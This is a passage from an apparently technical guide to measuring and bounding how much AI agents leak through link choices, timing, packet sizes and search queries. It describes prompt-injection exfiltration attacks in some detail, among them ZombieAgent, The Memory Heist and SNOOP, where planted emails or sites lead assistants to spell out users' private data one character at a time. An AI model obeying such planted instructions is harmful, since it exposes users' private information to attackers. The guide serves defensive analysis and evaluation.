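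| By what factor could any observer's expected gain rise? | Min-capacity | Matrix, or a count of observations for an upper bound | 1.20 bits (1.58 by counting) |
| How much did the observer learn in this run? | Dynamic leakage (Shannon version) | Matrix, prior and the observation | 0.09, 0.40 or 4.32 bits |
| How much likelier did this observation make any one value? | Pointwise maximal leakage | Matrix, prior and the observation | 0.69, 0.56 or 4.32 bits |
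| How far can a different record shift the probability of an observation? | ε in local differential privacy | Matrix | No finite value |

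## Bounding leakage through page loads and links

Counting the observations that an observer could tell apart gives an upper limit on min-capacity, even if the agent encodes the secret on purpose. For page loads, an evaluator can often count them without running the agent.

### Counting the choices

Suppose a page has *k* links and the agent opens exactly one. The observer sees one of *k* possible outcomes, so the choice leaks at most log₂ *k* bits. If the agent may also open nothing, the limit is log₂(*k* + 1). For the three links in the clinic example, the limit rises from 1.58 bits to 2 if the agent may stop at the portal.

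The number of bits leaked depends on the observer. If a directory has profiles of 16 clinics on its own site, the site's operator can learn up to 4 bits from which profile the agent opens. The internet provider learns nothing from the agent's choice unless the size or timing of the traffic reveals which one it opened.

When an agent loads several pages, the bits from each load add up because the total number of possibilities is the product of the number of choices at each load. The total depends on whether the observer sees the order of the loads and whether the agent may load a page twice. The table gives the limits for an agent that opens three pages from a list of ten.

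| What can vary | Possible observations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which three pages the agent opens, in an order that the observer cannot see | 120 | 6.91 bits |
| Which three pages, and their order | 720 | 9.49 bits |
| The same, with repeat visits allowed | 1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| The same, and the agent may stop before the third load | 1,111 | 10.12 bits |

The order in which an agent loads pages can leak information even when the list of pages reveals nothing. An agent that needs all ten pages can open them in 3,628,800 different orders, which is enough to encode 21.8 bits. Always loading the pages in alphabetical order would remove this leak.

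If an agent loads *n* pages and chooses each from at most *k* links, it can take at most *k*ⁿ different paths. A hostile website can therefore learn at most *n* log₂ *k* bits from the agent's path, even if it writes new links after each click and decides what each one means. The website also decides how many links to offer, unless the agent's software sets a maximum. Halving the number of links lowers the limit by only one bit per load, while halving the number of loads halves the total, so limiting loads is usually more useful.

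With 36 links, an attacker can assign one to each letter and digit, so each page load carries log₂ 36, or 5.17, bits. Four loads allow 36⁴ = 1,679,616 sequences, or 20.7 bits, which is more than the 19.9 bits needed to single out one person in a million. For example, an agent that knows the user's six-digit customer number could convert it to base 36 and send it in four page loads.

The number of possible values of the secret also limits the leakage. If there are 1,000 possible diagnoses, any number of page loads can leak at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits about the diagnosis.

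### ZombieAgent and The Memory Heist

Security researchers have attacked two commercial assistants using sets of links in which each link stands for a character. On 8 January, the security company Radware (2026) announced one of these attacks, ZombieAgent, which targeted ChatGPT. In earlier attacks, ChatGPT had added private data to the end of an attacker's web address, so OpenAI had restricted it to opening addresses exactly as it received them.

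Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attack got around this rule. The attacker emails the user a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space, with instructions the user may not notice. When the user later asks ChatGPT for help with the inbox, ChatGPT reads the email and opens the addresses that spell out the private text, without altering any of them. With 37 addresses, each load carries up to 5.21 bits, so the nine-character name in Radware's example takes nine loads, which leak at most 46.9 bits.

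The attack could reach the user's chat history, ChatGPT's stored memories and connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a filter on the user's network would not have detected them. Radware reported the problem in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it.

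*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude, which keeps a summary of the user's past conversations. Claude's page-fetching tool refused any address that Claude had composed itself. It accepted addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared as links on a page it had already fetched. Paul exploited the permission to follow links by building a site where every page linked to 27 more, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. The server created these pages as Claude reached them. In a test with Paul as the user, a fake identity check on the site persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, and the attack also obtained the user's employer and home town.

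Spelling "ayush-paul" took ten page loads after the home page, each leaking at most 4.75 bits, for a limit of 47.5 bits. A name conveys less than that because names are not random strings. A filter that checked outgoing addresses for the user's name might have stopped this attack, since the last address contained the full name. It would not have stopped ZombieAgent, which sent one character per request, and Paul could have evaded the filter by labelling the links with meaningless codes.

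*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. But Claude can still open search results, so an attacker with many pages in the search index can learn something from which page Claude opens.

### Opening only addresses that a crawler has seen

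OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a general rule for ChatGPT, which opens an address automatically only if a web crawler has already recorded that exact address as public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations. If the address isn't recorded, ChatGPT tries a different website or warns the user and lets them decide. OpenAI judged a list of trusted sites inadequate, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one.

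The rule aims to stop the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the user's data. But the agent's choice between two such addresses can still depend on that data, so the rule reduces how many bits each page load can leak, but not to zero.

If an agent could compose an address of 1,000 characters, each from a set of 64, one page load could carry 6,000 bits. Under OpenAI's rule, one load carries at most log₂ *N* bits, where *N* is the number of indexed pages that the attacker can see the agent load, usually pages on the attacker's own site. The table compares the rules for a short secret (one diagnosis among 1,000) and a long one (a letter of 1,000 characters stored at 8 bits each).

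| What the agent may open | Limit per load | Loads for the diagnosis | Loads for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any address of 1,000 characters | 6,000 bits | 1 | 2 |
| One of 10,000 usable indexed pages | 13.3 bits | 1 | 603 |
| One of 37 ready-made addresses, as in ZombieAgent | 5.21 bits | 2 | 1,536 |
| One of 27 links on each page, as in The Memory Heist | 4.75 bits | 3 | 1,683 |

OpenAI's rule therefore makes it much harder to steal a document but does little to protect a diagnosis. The number of usable pages also depends on the observer. A tracker that can recognise visits to 100 million indexed pages could learn up to 26.6 bits from one page load, although it would learn that much only if an agent were encoding the secret for it.

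*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, makes a similar objection. Anyone with a larger website or blog probably has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. An attacker could also use thousands of pages and teach the agent what each one stands for. Rehberger described the one-address-per-letter trick in 2023, and notes that OpenAI's technical paper on the rule also mentions it. He still considers the rule a significant improvement.

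Rehberger also proposes that OpenAI cache each page for a few minutes, so that a second load never reaches the website, or bar the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Neither restriction helps much against short secrets, because four loads from 36 pages without repeats still allow 1,413,720 sequences. That is 20.4 bits instead of 20.7, which is enough to identify one person among a million.

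A ban on repeat visits has more effect over a long session. An attacker with 36 pages could learn at most about 140 bits, or 17 characters of plain text, however long the session lasted. But the attacker can get around the ban by adding pages. ZombieAgent already had a version with a separate address for each character in each position, which let the attacker restore the order of the text. With 360 such addresses, an agent can spell any ten characters without opening the same address twice.

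If an agent reads only cached pages and never makes a live request, site operators see nothing, whatever the secret is, so page loads leak zero bits to them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, reports that the setting was reaching personal accounts in June.

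### How reliably an honest agent's choices leak

ZombieAgent and The Memory Heist worked only if the attacker could get the assistant to spell something out. Liang and colleagues' SNOOP attack doesn't require this, because it reconstructs users' questions from the links that agents choose.

Liang and colleagues first compared six channels on a single task, the question about influenza and COVID-19 in children. The attacker's page offered four references, exactly one of which matched what the agent needed at that point. Each channel used a different kind of signal, such as which link the agent opened or how many requests it made, and the server had to identify the needed reference from that signal. Liang and colleagues changed which signal stood for which reference between trials, so that a habit such as always opening the first link would not distort the results.

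The table gives each channel's theoretical capacity and measured reliability. The trigger rate is the share of trials that produced any usable signal, and the accuracy is calculated from only those trials. The last column converts the accuracy to mutual information, assuming the four possibilities are equally likely and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

| Channel | What the server observes | Theoretical capacity | Trigger rate | Accuracy | Mutual information |
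|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether the agent requests a page | 1 bit per round | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.35 bits over two rounds |
| Choice | Which of *k* links it opens | log₂ *k* | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.57 bits |
| Count | How many requests it makes, from *k* possible numbers | log₂ *k* | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.75 bits |
| Sequence | The order in which it opens *m* pages | log₂ *m*! | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 bits |
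| Timing | How long it waits, in *b* ranges | log₂ *b* | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.37 bits |
| Size | How much data it fetches, in *b* ranges | log₂ *b* | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.45 bits |

For the choice channel, the calculation starts from the 2 bits of uncertainty among four equally likely references. After seeing the click, the attacker is still unsure whether the inference is right, which is worth 0.335 bits at 93.8% accuracy. If it is wrong, in 6.2% of cases, three possibilities remain:

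I = 2 − 0.335 − 0.062 × log₂ 3 = 1.57 bits

Fano's inequality implies that any other pattern of errors with the same accuracy would leak at least this much. The min-entropy leakage is higher, because the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.25 to 0.938:

log₂(0.938 / 0.25) = 1.91 bits

Including the 1.3% of trials without a signal lowers these figures only slightly, to 1.55 and 1.89 bits, if those failures are unrelated to the secret. The size channel's leakage falls from 0.45 to 0.19 bits because most of its trials produced no signal.

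The choice channel comes close to its 2-bit ceiling even though the agent is not trying to leak anything. When an attacker writes the links, the counting limit is therefore a realistic estimate as well as a worst case. The order of an honest agent's requests falls much further below its limit, leaking only 0.59 bits about the four possibilities, because agents rearrange their requests or send several at once. An agent that deliberately encodes information in its request order could control that order reliably, so a budget for that case still has to count every possible order.

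Adding links makes each inference less reliable. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with four clearly different references to 50% with 16. Under the same assumptions, the mutual information falls to 1.05 bits, but the min-entropy leakage rises to 3 bits because seeing the click makes a correct guess eight times as likely. An attacker would therefore prefer 16 links if a good guess is enough, but four if they need to be nearly certain. With references that overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell from 62% with four links to 13% with 16.

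Liang and colleagues also tested more detailed secrets, with up to four levels of increasingly specific topics. Accuracy was 14% when the page asked for the most specific level in one step, and 49% when it narrowed the topic down one level at a time. It would have been 77% if each level had been as reliable as the original test, so finer distinctions were harder to infer. The leakage can still be large at 49%. If each level offers four links, there are 256 possible end points, and a 49% chance of finding the right one corresponds to 7 bits out of a possible 8.

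### The full SNOOP attack

In the full attack, the topics on the attacker's site come from public databases, such as a catalogue of medical terms, and a language model supplies any that are missing. The server saves its progress between visits. If the agent ignores a set of links, the server shows them again, goes back a level or returns to another part of the agent's task. A language model then reconstructs the user's question from the agent's recorded choices.

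Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research, each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of dialogue from TREC iKAT, a collection of conversations based on 26 personal profiles. For each question, they counted how many of its main concepts the attack recovered. A concept close to the right one in a public knowledge base, such as "endocrine disease" for "type 2 diabetes", earned half a point.

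| Result, averaged over agents and models | StackExchange questions | iKAT dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a usable path | 94% | 83% |
| F1 for concepts in the user's question | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| F1 for facts in the user's profile | Not applicable | 0.80 |
| Sets of links shown per question or turn | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The scores for concepts cover only the runs that produced a usable path. Counting the other runs as zero would lower the scores to roughly 0.84 and 0.66. The setup also favoured the attacker, because Liang and colleagues used preliminary runs to find pages that the agents open early, and planted the link on 2,600 of them in a stored copy of the web. The 94% therefore doesn't show how often an agent would come across a planted link on the open web.

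Leakage depended more on the agent than on the model. Codex leaked the most on StackExchange, with an F1 of 0.97, against 0.85 to 0.87 for the other three. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarising pages or delegating research to other agents may hide some of an agent's choices. Leakage also varied by subject in the dialogues, where F1 was 0.89 for health but 0.44 for household matters, and the score for individual profiles ranged from zero to above 0.9.

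An F1 score doesn't convert directly into bits, but the number of possible click sequences still limits what the clicks can reveal. If every page offered four links, 6.5 choices could carry at most 13 bits, enough to distinguish about 8,000 kinds of question. That may be enough to reconstruct a question in detail, because identifying one of the 500 test questions takes only 9 bits and a language model can infer related concepts from the topic.

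The agent's first choices leaked most of the information. On StackExchange, the attack recovered 54% of the concepts after one level of links and 76% after five, with almost no gain from the fifth. A budget that stopped the agent after one choice on each part of its task would still have let the attacker recover about 70% of what it recovered after five levels.

A language model might also produce a plausible question without learning anything from the agent. Liang and colleagues tested for this with two controls, using Codex and GPT-5.5. In the random-choice control, they replaced each link that the agent chose with a random one from the same page and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The F1 for concepts fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on StackExchange and from 0.80 to 0.09 on the dialogues. In the prior-only control, the language model received general information about the subject area but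 none of the agent's choices, and scored 0.13 and 0.12. These scores count runs without a usable path as zero. The real choices therefore supplied most of the information, at least for this agent and model. An evaluator can use the random-choice score as a baseline, since it is what an attacker would get from clicks that leak nothing.

### Why existing defences had little effect

None of the four defences that Liang and colleagues tested lowered SNOOP's scores much. Spotlighting marks text from the web as untrusted, Firewalls filters what enters and leaves the agent's tools, Task Shield checks that each action serves the user's task, and Fides, by Costa and colleagues, is an information-flow control system. Each reduced the share of runs with a usable path by at most seven percentage points. A click on a relevant reference contains no private text and helps the agent with its task, so a check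 for private text or off-task actions would not block it. By contrast, when attackers planted instructions to send a secret directly, the agents sent it in full in only 0.38% of trials. Liang and colleagues propose fetching every link on a page so that the agent's choice is harder to see, which cut the F1 on StackExchange to 0.39.

They did not test a rule like OpenAI's. Such a rule would block SNOOP in its present form, because the server creates pages during the attack that the crawler would not have seen. But a tree with four levels and four links per page needs only 340 pages below its home page. An attacker could publish them in advance and wait for the crawler to record them, although the topics could then no longer adapt to each user. Anthropic's ban on following links from fetched pages would stop the attack at the planted reference, but it also prevents Claude from following useful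 references between pages.

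## Bounding leakage through timing, sizes and traffic patterns

Encryption hides the text of a page from the internet provider, but not where the traffic goes, how much of it there is or when it flows. A budget that counts only an agent's choice of links therefore misses whatever the agent reveals through the timing and size of its traffic.

### What encryption leaves visible

Most websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, TLS preserves length:

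size of encrypted data = size of original data + a small constant

An observer on the network can see the size of each packet, count the packets in each direction, and time the gaps between them.

Some of these features repeat information that a budget has already counted. Suppose an agent opens one of 16 pages on a site, and each page has a different size. The provider can tell from the size which page the agent opened, but it learns at most the same 4 bits as the site's operator. Sizes add to the total only if the agent can vary them independently of which page it opens, for example by breaking off a download.

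An agent's software can delay and pad its own requests, but it can't pad the pages that a site sends back. Only the site or a relay between the agent and the observer, such as a VPN server, can do that.

### Counting delays and sizes

If an observer can tell *b* different delays apart, each event leaks at most log₂ *b* bits through its timing, and *n* events leak at most *n* log₂ *b*. Choosing *b* is difficult. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time at which a system sends one packet can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information. In practice, the observer's clock and network noise limit this amount. If an agent can wait up to 10 seconds and the observer measures to the millisecond, there are 10,000 possible delays, so each delay can carry up to 13.3 bits.

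Noise lowers the limit, and the min-capacity formula shows by how much. Suppose the agent chooses a delay between 0 and *T* seconds, and the network adds a random delay between 0 and *w* seconds, with every value equally likely. Arrival times then spread over *T* + *w* seconds, and the highest probability density at any of them is 1/*w*. Adding up the column maxima, with an integral in place of the sum, gives:

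min-capacity = log₂ [(*T* + *w*)/*w*] = log₂(1 + *T*/*w*)

With *T* = 10 seconds and *w* = 0.1 seconds, the limit falls from 13.3 bits to 6.7. Lowering it to 1 bit would require random delays of up to 10 seconds, as long as the longest deliberate delay. The limit applies to each event separately, so an agent could repeat the same delay until the observer could average out the noise. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) warns that added noise controls timing channels only for specific workloads, and that researchers have built channels that withstand it.

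The calculation for sizes is the same. A request of up to 4,096 bytes can carry 12 bits in its length. Padding it to a multiple of 512 bytes leaves eight possible sizes, or 3 bits. Padding every request to 4,096 bytes leaves one possible size, and so 0 bits, but a 500-byte request then uses eight times as much bandwidth as it would with 512-byte padding.

An honest agent leaks far less through timing than these limits allow. In the SNOOP experiments by Liang and colleagues, timing leaked 0.37 of a possible 2 bits. Each attempt took 26.5 seconds, compared with 6.4 for leaking through the choice of a link. Timing leaked about 0.012 bits per second, a twentieth of the roughly 0.24 leaked through links, when trials without a signal are included. A worst-case budget still has to use the noise formula.

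### Which sites a research agent contacts

For agents that visit many sites, the destinations reveal more than the timing. Jeong and colleagues tested this with research agents running on the user's own machine, where the provider sees each connection separately. They gave 163 research questions from three public collections to agents such as GPT Researcher and recorded the domains the agents contacted. The attacker showed GPT-4o five domain lists, each paired with its question, then asked it to reconstruct the question behind a new list.

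GPT-4 scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 on four scales. On one collection, the attack scored 0.77 for the question's purpose, 0.735 for the type of source the question called for, and only 0.52 for its exact subject. The headline figure of "over 73%" comes from the first two scores. Under this scoring, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" counts as a successful reconstruction of a question comparing the visas that Italy and Spain offer to digital nomads.

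These scores are not shares of the information in the question, and an attack can score well above zero with very little evidence. When the attacker saw 2% of the domains, or one or two per question, it still scored 0.35 for purpose and 0.41 for source type.

Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the results. The score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.725, while a separate rating of overall similarity rose from 0.415 to 0.455. A model trained on timing data might infer more from it than GPT-4o did from a handful of examples, but the domain names already revealed a great deal.

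An agent that contacts 70 of 10,000 possible sites can choose among about 2⁵⁹⁷ sets, so its choice of sites can leak at most 597 bits, not counting order and timing. With seven sites, the limit is 81 bits. An agent could often manage with a tenth as many sites. When Jeong and colleagues cut the domains to a tenth, a language model rated the agents' reports at 8.54, compared with 8.55 with all the domains, while the attack's score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

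Leakage also builds up over several days. In a second experiment, synthetic users, each with 32 recorded traits, asked three to five questions a day for a week. After three sessions, the attack scored above 0.7 on six to ten traits for most users. After seven, it usually did so on 12 to 14, and on 19 in the best case. The questions were designed to reflect five of each user's traits, which made the attack easier. The highest scores can also overstate the leakage. The attack scored 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for veteran status, but an attacker who saw no traffic would also guess these well, because most adults are insured and are not veterans.

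The main defence was to run decoy questions alongside the real one. With five decoys, the attack's scores fell by an average of 29%. The overall similarity rating fell most, by 58%, while the scores for purpose and source type fell by 27% and 20%. The agent does about six times as much work because it has to research each decoy too.

Decoys achieve so little because they still leave the observer with only a few candidates. Suppose an observer recovers six questions, one real and five decoys, but can't tell which is real. If each question concerns a different one of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, the observer has narrowed 1,000 candidates to six. This leaks 7.4 of the 10 bits, so the decoys hide only 2.6. Decoys on related topics hide even less, because the shared topic is still visible.

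### Which agent a user talks to

If the agent runs in the cloud, the provider no longer sees which sites it visits, only encrypted traffic between the user and the company that runs the agent. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this traffic reveals which agent someone is using. They recorded 7,311 conversations with 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. Their attack, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each direction, and passes the counts to a neural network.

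The traffic patterns come from the tools an agent uses. An agent that generates images sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large file. One that draws diagrams waits a long time for an outside service. AgentPrint identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.82 from ChatGPT traffic alone, and 0.87 when the observer also saw related traffic, such as visits to links in the agent's reply.

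In the second case the accuracy was 86.7%. If all 50 agents are equally likely, the observer starts with 5.6 bits of uncertainty. The min-entropy leakage is then log₂(0.867 × 50), or 5.4 bits, and by Fano's inequality the mutual information is at least 4.3 bits. Real traffic would probably leak less, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online, and they designed the questions to trigger each agent's special functions.

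The choice of agent can itself be sensitive, as with an agent for medical diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues also inferred people's occupations from the agents they use, by comparing those agents with the work activities in a US government database. They asked 49 people to pick and rank the agents they would use at work, and added errors to match AgentPrint's error rate. The person's occupational group was among the attack's top three guesses 69% of the time.

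That figure is weak evidence of leakage, because 33 of the 49 people belonged to the three most common groups, so always naming those three would have been right 67% of the time. The difference is clearer with a single guess, where the attack was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always naming the largest group. This corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of 0.8 bits.

### What a conversation is about

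An agent that runs on the user's machine often still relies on a model in the cloud, so each step of its work sends text to the model's provider and brings back a reply. Many services stream replies, sending each *token*, a word or part of a word, as soon as the model produces it. The packet sizes then reveal the lengths of the tokens, and the pauses between packets also leak information. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstracts of two papers on techniques that let models produce predictable text faster. In one paper, attackers identified which of 50 prompts a user had sent by watching how many tokens arrived at a time. They were right between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the technique, even with the model's randomness turned up. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage was between 3.6 and 5.6 bits.

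McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer can pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 versions of the question and sending each version 100 times. They also sent the models 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

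McDonald and Bar Or measured the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and would be about 46% here for random guessing. The best classifier reached at least 90% for 21 of the 28 models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For one Mistral model, the same type of classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone. But timing revealed slightly more than sizes for Google's models, which sent many tokens together and so hid the individual lengths.

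McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming projection is that, for 17 models, an observer conducting mass surveillance could find a fifth of the conversations on a target topic without any false alarms, if about one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. The evidence for this is thin, and they advise a conservative reading. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% straight to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the conversations on the topic. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce exactly that drop. A projection of 100% therefore means that there were no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size, which is too small to rule out several false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations.

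A less accurate observer could still do harm. If it found a fifth of the target conversations and raised one false alarm per 2,340 conversations, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. But someone who triggered an alarm would be about 450 times as likely to have asked about the topic as they were before the alarm, a pointwise leakage of 8.8 bits.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which defences worked unusually poorly:

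| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Injecting fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Some other models benefited more. With fake packets, the score from sizes alone fell from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or collected their data.

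Random padding protects poorly because the leakage adds up over a reply. Suppose tokens have 1 to 16 characters and the provider adds a random number of characters from 0 to 15. A padded token can have 31 sizes, each with a probability of at most 1/16, so it leaks at most log₂(31/16), or 0.95 bits. A reply of 200 tokens can therefore leak up to 191 bits. Padding every token to 16 characters would reduce this leakage to zero and reveal only the number of tokens. McDonald and Bar Or put the average token at about 4.5 characters, and random padding already brings that to 12, so padding to 16 would not add much more data.

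An agent can leak less by requesting each reply in one piece, so that an observer sees one size and one delay per step. This has little downside because an agent's program generally needs the whole reply before it can act, whereas a person likes to see it appear word by word.

### Releasing actions on a fixed clock

All of these attacks depend on timing or sizes that vary with the secret. A system can remove that dependence by sending the same amount of data at every tick of a clock. If the agent has nothing to send, the system sends filler that looks the same from outside. Without the filler, an observer could see at each tick whether the agent had acted, and an hour of one-second ticks could carry 3,600 bits.

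With filler, only the time when the traffic stops can depend on the secret. A session of up to 3,600 one-second ticks can end at 3,600 different times, so it leaks at most log₂ 3,600, or 11.8 bits. Restricting sessions to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048 seconds, or the full hour, leaves 13 possible lengths and lowers the limit to 3.7 bits, but some sessions then last almost twice as long as they need to. If every session lasts an hour, the limit is zero.

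*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) studies a more selective approach, which adds delays so that the program takes the same time for every secret in a group. It tries to leave the observer as uncertain as possible without slowing the program too much. Finding the best fixed set of delays is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the paper uses an approximation.

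The choice of measure matters here as well. Suppose the clinic agent takes 4 minutes for migraine, 5 for epilepsy, 6 for Parkinson's disease and 20 for MS. Extending the migraine and epilepsy sessions to 6 minutes adds only 1.4 minutes on average and cuts the mutual information from 1.53 bits to 0.29. But a 20-minute session still reveals that the user has MS. Hiding that too would require every session to last 20 minutes, an average delay of 14.7 minutes.

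A fixed clock either uses extra bandwidth or slows the agent down. For example, an agent that loads 40 pages of 2 megabytes in ten minutes needs 80 megabytes. A clock that carries 1 megabyte per second would send 600 megabytes in that time, and each page would take at least two seconds. At 0.2 megabytes per second, it would send only 120 megabytes, but each page would take ten seconds.

The right clock also depends on who is observing. If the observer is the internet provider, all traffic must go through one relay, because otherwise the provider can see the destinations. A site operator never sees filler that goes only as far as the relay, so it can tell at which ticks the agent contacted its site. The timing of ten requests spread over 3,600 ticks can carry 96 bits. If the agent sent them at fixed intervals, the timing would reveal only when they started and how many there were.

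### Predictive mitigation

An agent that spends most of its time waiting needs a lot of filler. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced a method that delays events instead. It can meet any given limit on leakage, but reduces performance somewhat. The system predicts when the next events will occur, using only information that isn't secret, and releases them on that schedule. If an event is ready early, it waits for its slot. If it's late, the observer sees an empty slot and the system switches to a slower schedule. Events that keep to the schedule reveal nothing, so information leaks only when a prediction is wrong.

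Suppose the schedule starts with one slot per second, and the interval doubles after each empty slot. The bound follows from two observations.

1. The number of empty slots is small. The first costs 1 second, the second 2 and the third 4, so *m* empty slots take at least 2^*m* − 1 seconds. An hour has room for only 11, because 12 would take 4,095 seconds.
2. Each of them has a limited number of possible positions. At one-second intervals, an hour has 3,600 slots, and the first empty slot is one of these or never occurs, which makes 3,601 possibilities. At two-second intervals there are at most 1,801 possibilities, at four-second intervals 901, and so on.

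The release times depend only on these positions. The limit is therefore:

log₂ 3,601 + log₂ 1,801 + log₂ 901 + … + log₂ 4 ≈ 75.5 bits

If the agent can also stop at any time, it can leak up to 11.8 more bits, for a total of 87.3. In general, a session of *T* seconds has at most log₂(*T* + 1) empty slots, each leaking at most log₂(*T* + 1) bits, so their positions leak at most [log₂(*T* + 1)]² bits. The leakage grows slowly with session length, so extending the session from one hour to two adds only about 13 bits to the 75.5. Without timing control, the agent could leak another 3,600 bits.

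The actual bound can be much lower. If the system allows only three empty slots and ends the session at a fourth, their positions leak at most 32.4 bits. However, ending the session is also visible and counts as a stopping time.

| Rule for a one-hour session | Limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send or stay silent at each second | 3,600 bits | None |
| Predictive schedule with doubling intervals | 87.3 bits | Delays, which can become long |
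| Fixed clock with filler | 11.8 bits | Filler traffic until the session ends |
| Fixed clock with filler and 13 permitted lengths | 3.7 bits | Sessions up to about twice as long |
| Fixed clock with filler for the full hour | 0 bits | An hour of traffic for every task |

Predictive mitigation suits regular workloads better than browsing agents. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* argues that real workloads are hard to predict, and that the method slows a program down even when variation in its timing is harmless. An agent may load one page in a second and then wait 100 seconds for a model's reply. Under the doubling rule, that pause at the start of a session produces six empty slots. The next action goes out after 127 seconds, and the interval is now 64 seconds. Forty more page loads would take at least 43 minutes, unless the system shortens the interval again and counts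 any further wrong predictions against the leakage budget.

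## Measuring leakage through search queries and personalised results

Sending padded packets on a fixed schedule can hide an agent's searches from the internet provider, but the search engine still has to read them. Search engines and shops are involved in two different leaks. In the first, the agent's private context affects what it types and clicks, which reveals some of that context to the service. In the second, the service already has a profile of the user and tailors its results to it. Anyone who sees those results, or an answer based on them, can then learn about the profile. This could include a colleague who reads the agent's report, though the service itself learns nothing new from this second leak.

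A leak through search queries can lead to a leak through personalised results. If an agent searches for multiple sclerosis drugs from the user's account, the service may add the disease to the user's profile and show related results later, when somebody else is looking.

### What agents type and click

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes leakage through search queries in a widely used product. ChatGPT rewrites a question into one or more queries for outside search providers, and may use saved memories to do so. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, ChatGPT may turn a request for nearby restaurants into "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI does not pass on the user's account details or network address, so the provider receives these personal details without learning whose they are, unless the queries identify the user.

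SPILLage, the shopping study by Roh and colleagues, classifies such disclosures by channel and directness. An agent can disclose a detail through *content*, the text it types, or through *behaviour*, such as clicks and scrolling. A disclosure is *explicit* if the detail appears word for word in the text or on the clicked element, and *implicit* if an observer has to infer it.

Roh and colleagues ran GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in two agent frameworks. Browser-Use takes many small steps, such as clicks and keystrokes, while AutoGen takes fewer, larger ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in Browser-Use, which ran 90 tasks on each site. All the examples concern a user whose divorce is irrelevant to the purchase.

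| Kind of disclosure | Example | Amazon, events | Amazon, reported rate per action | eBay, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Types "recently divorced" | 182 | 0.12 | 58 |
| Implicit content | Types "single mom" | 325 | 0.11 | 62 |
| Explicit behaviour | Clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | 905 | 0.33 | 28 |
| Implicit behaviour | Scrolls through products for single mothers | 45 | 0.02 | 58 |

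The paper's counts are more reliable than its rates. It gives a rate of 0.33 events per action for Amazon, but 905 events in about 1,720 actions would be 0.53. For eBay, it gives two contradictory sets of rates.

The study's headline ratio of five disclosures through behaviour to one through text covers only explicit events on Amazon in this one configuration. Including implicit events lowers the Amazon ratio to 950 disclosures through behaviour against 507 through text. On eBay, text disclosures outnumbered behavioural ones by 120 to 86. A monitor that tracked only clicks or only text would therefore miss a large share of what agents disclose.

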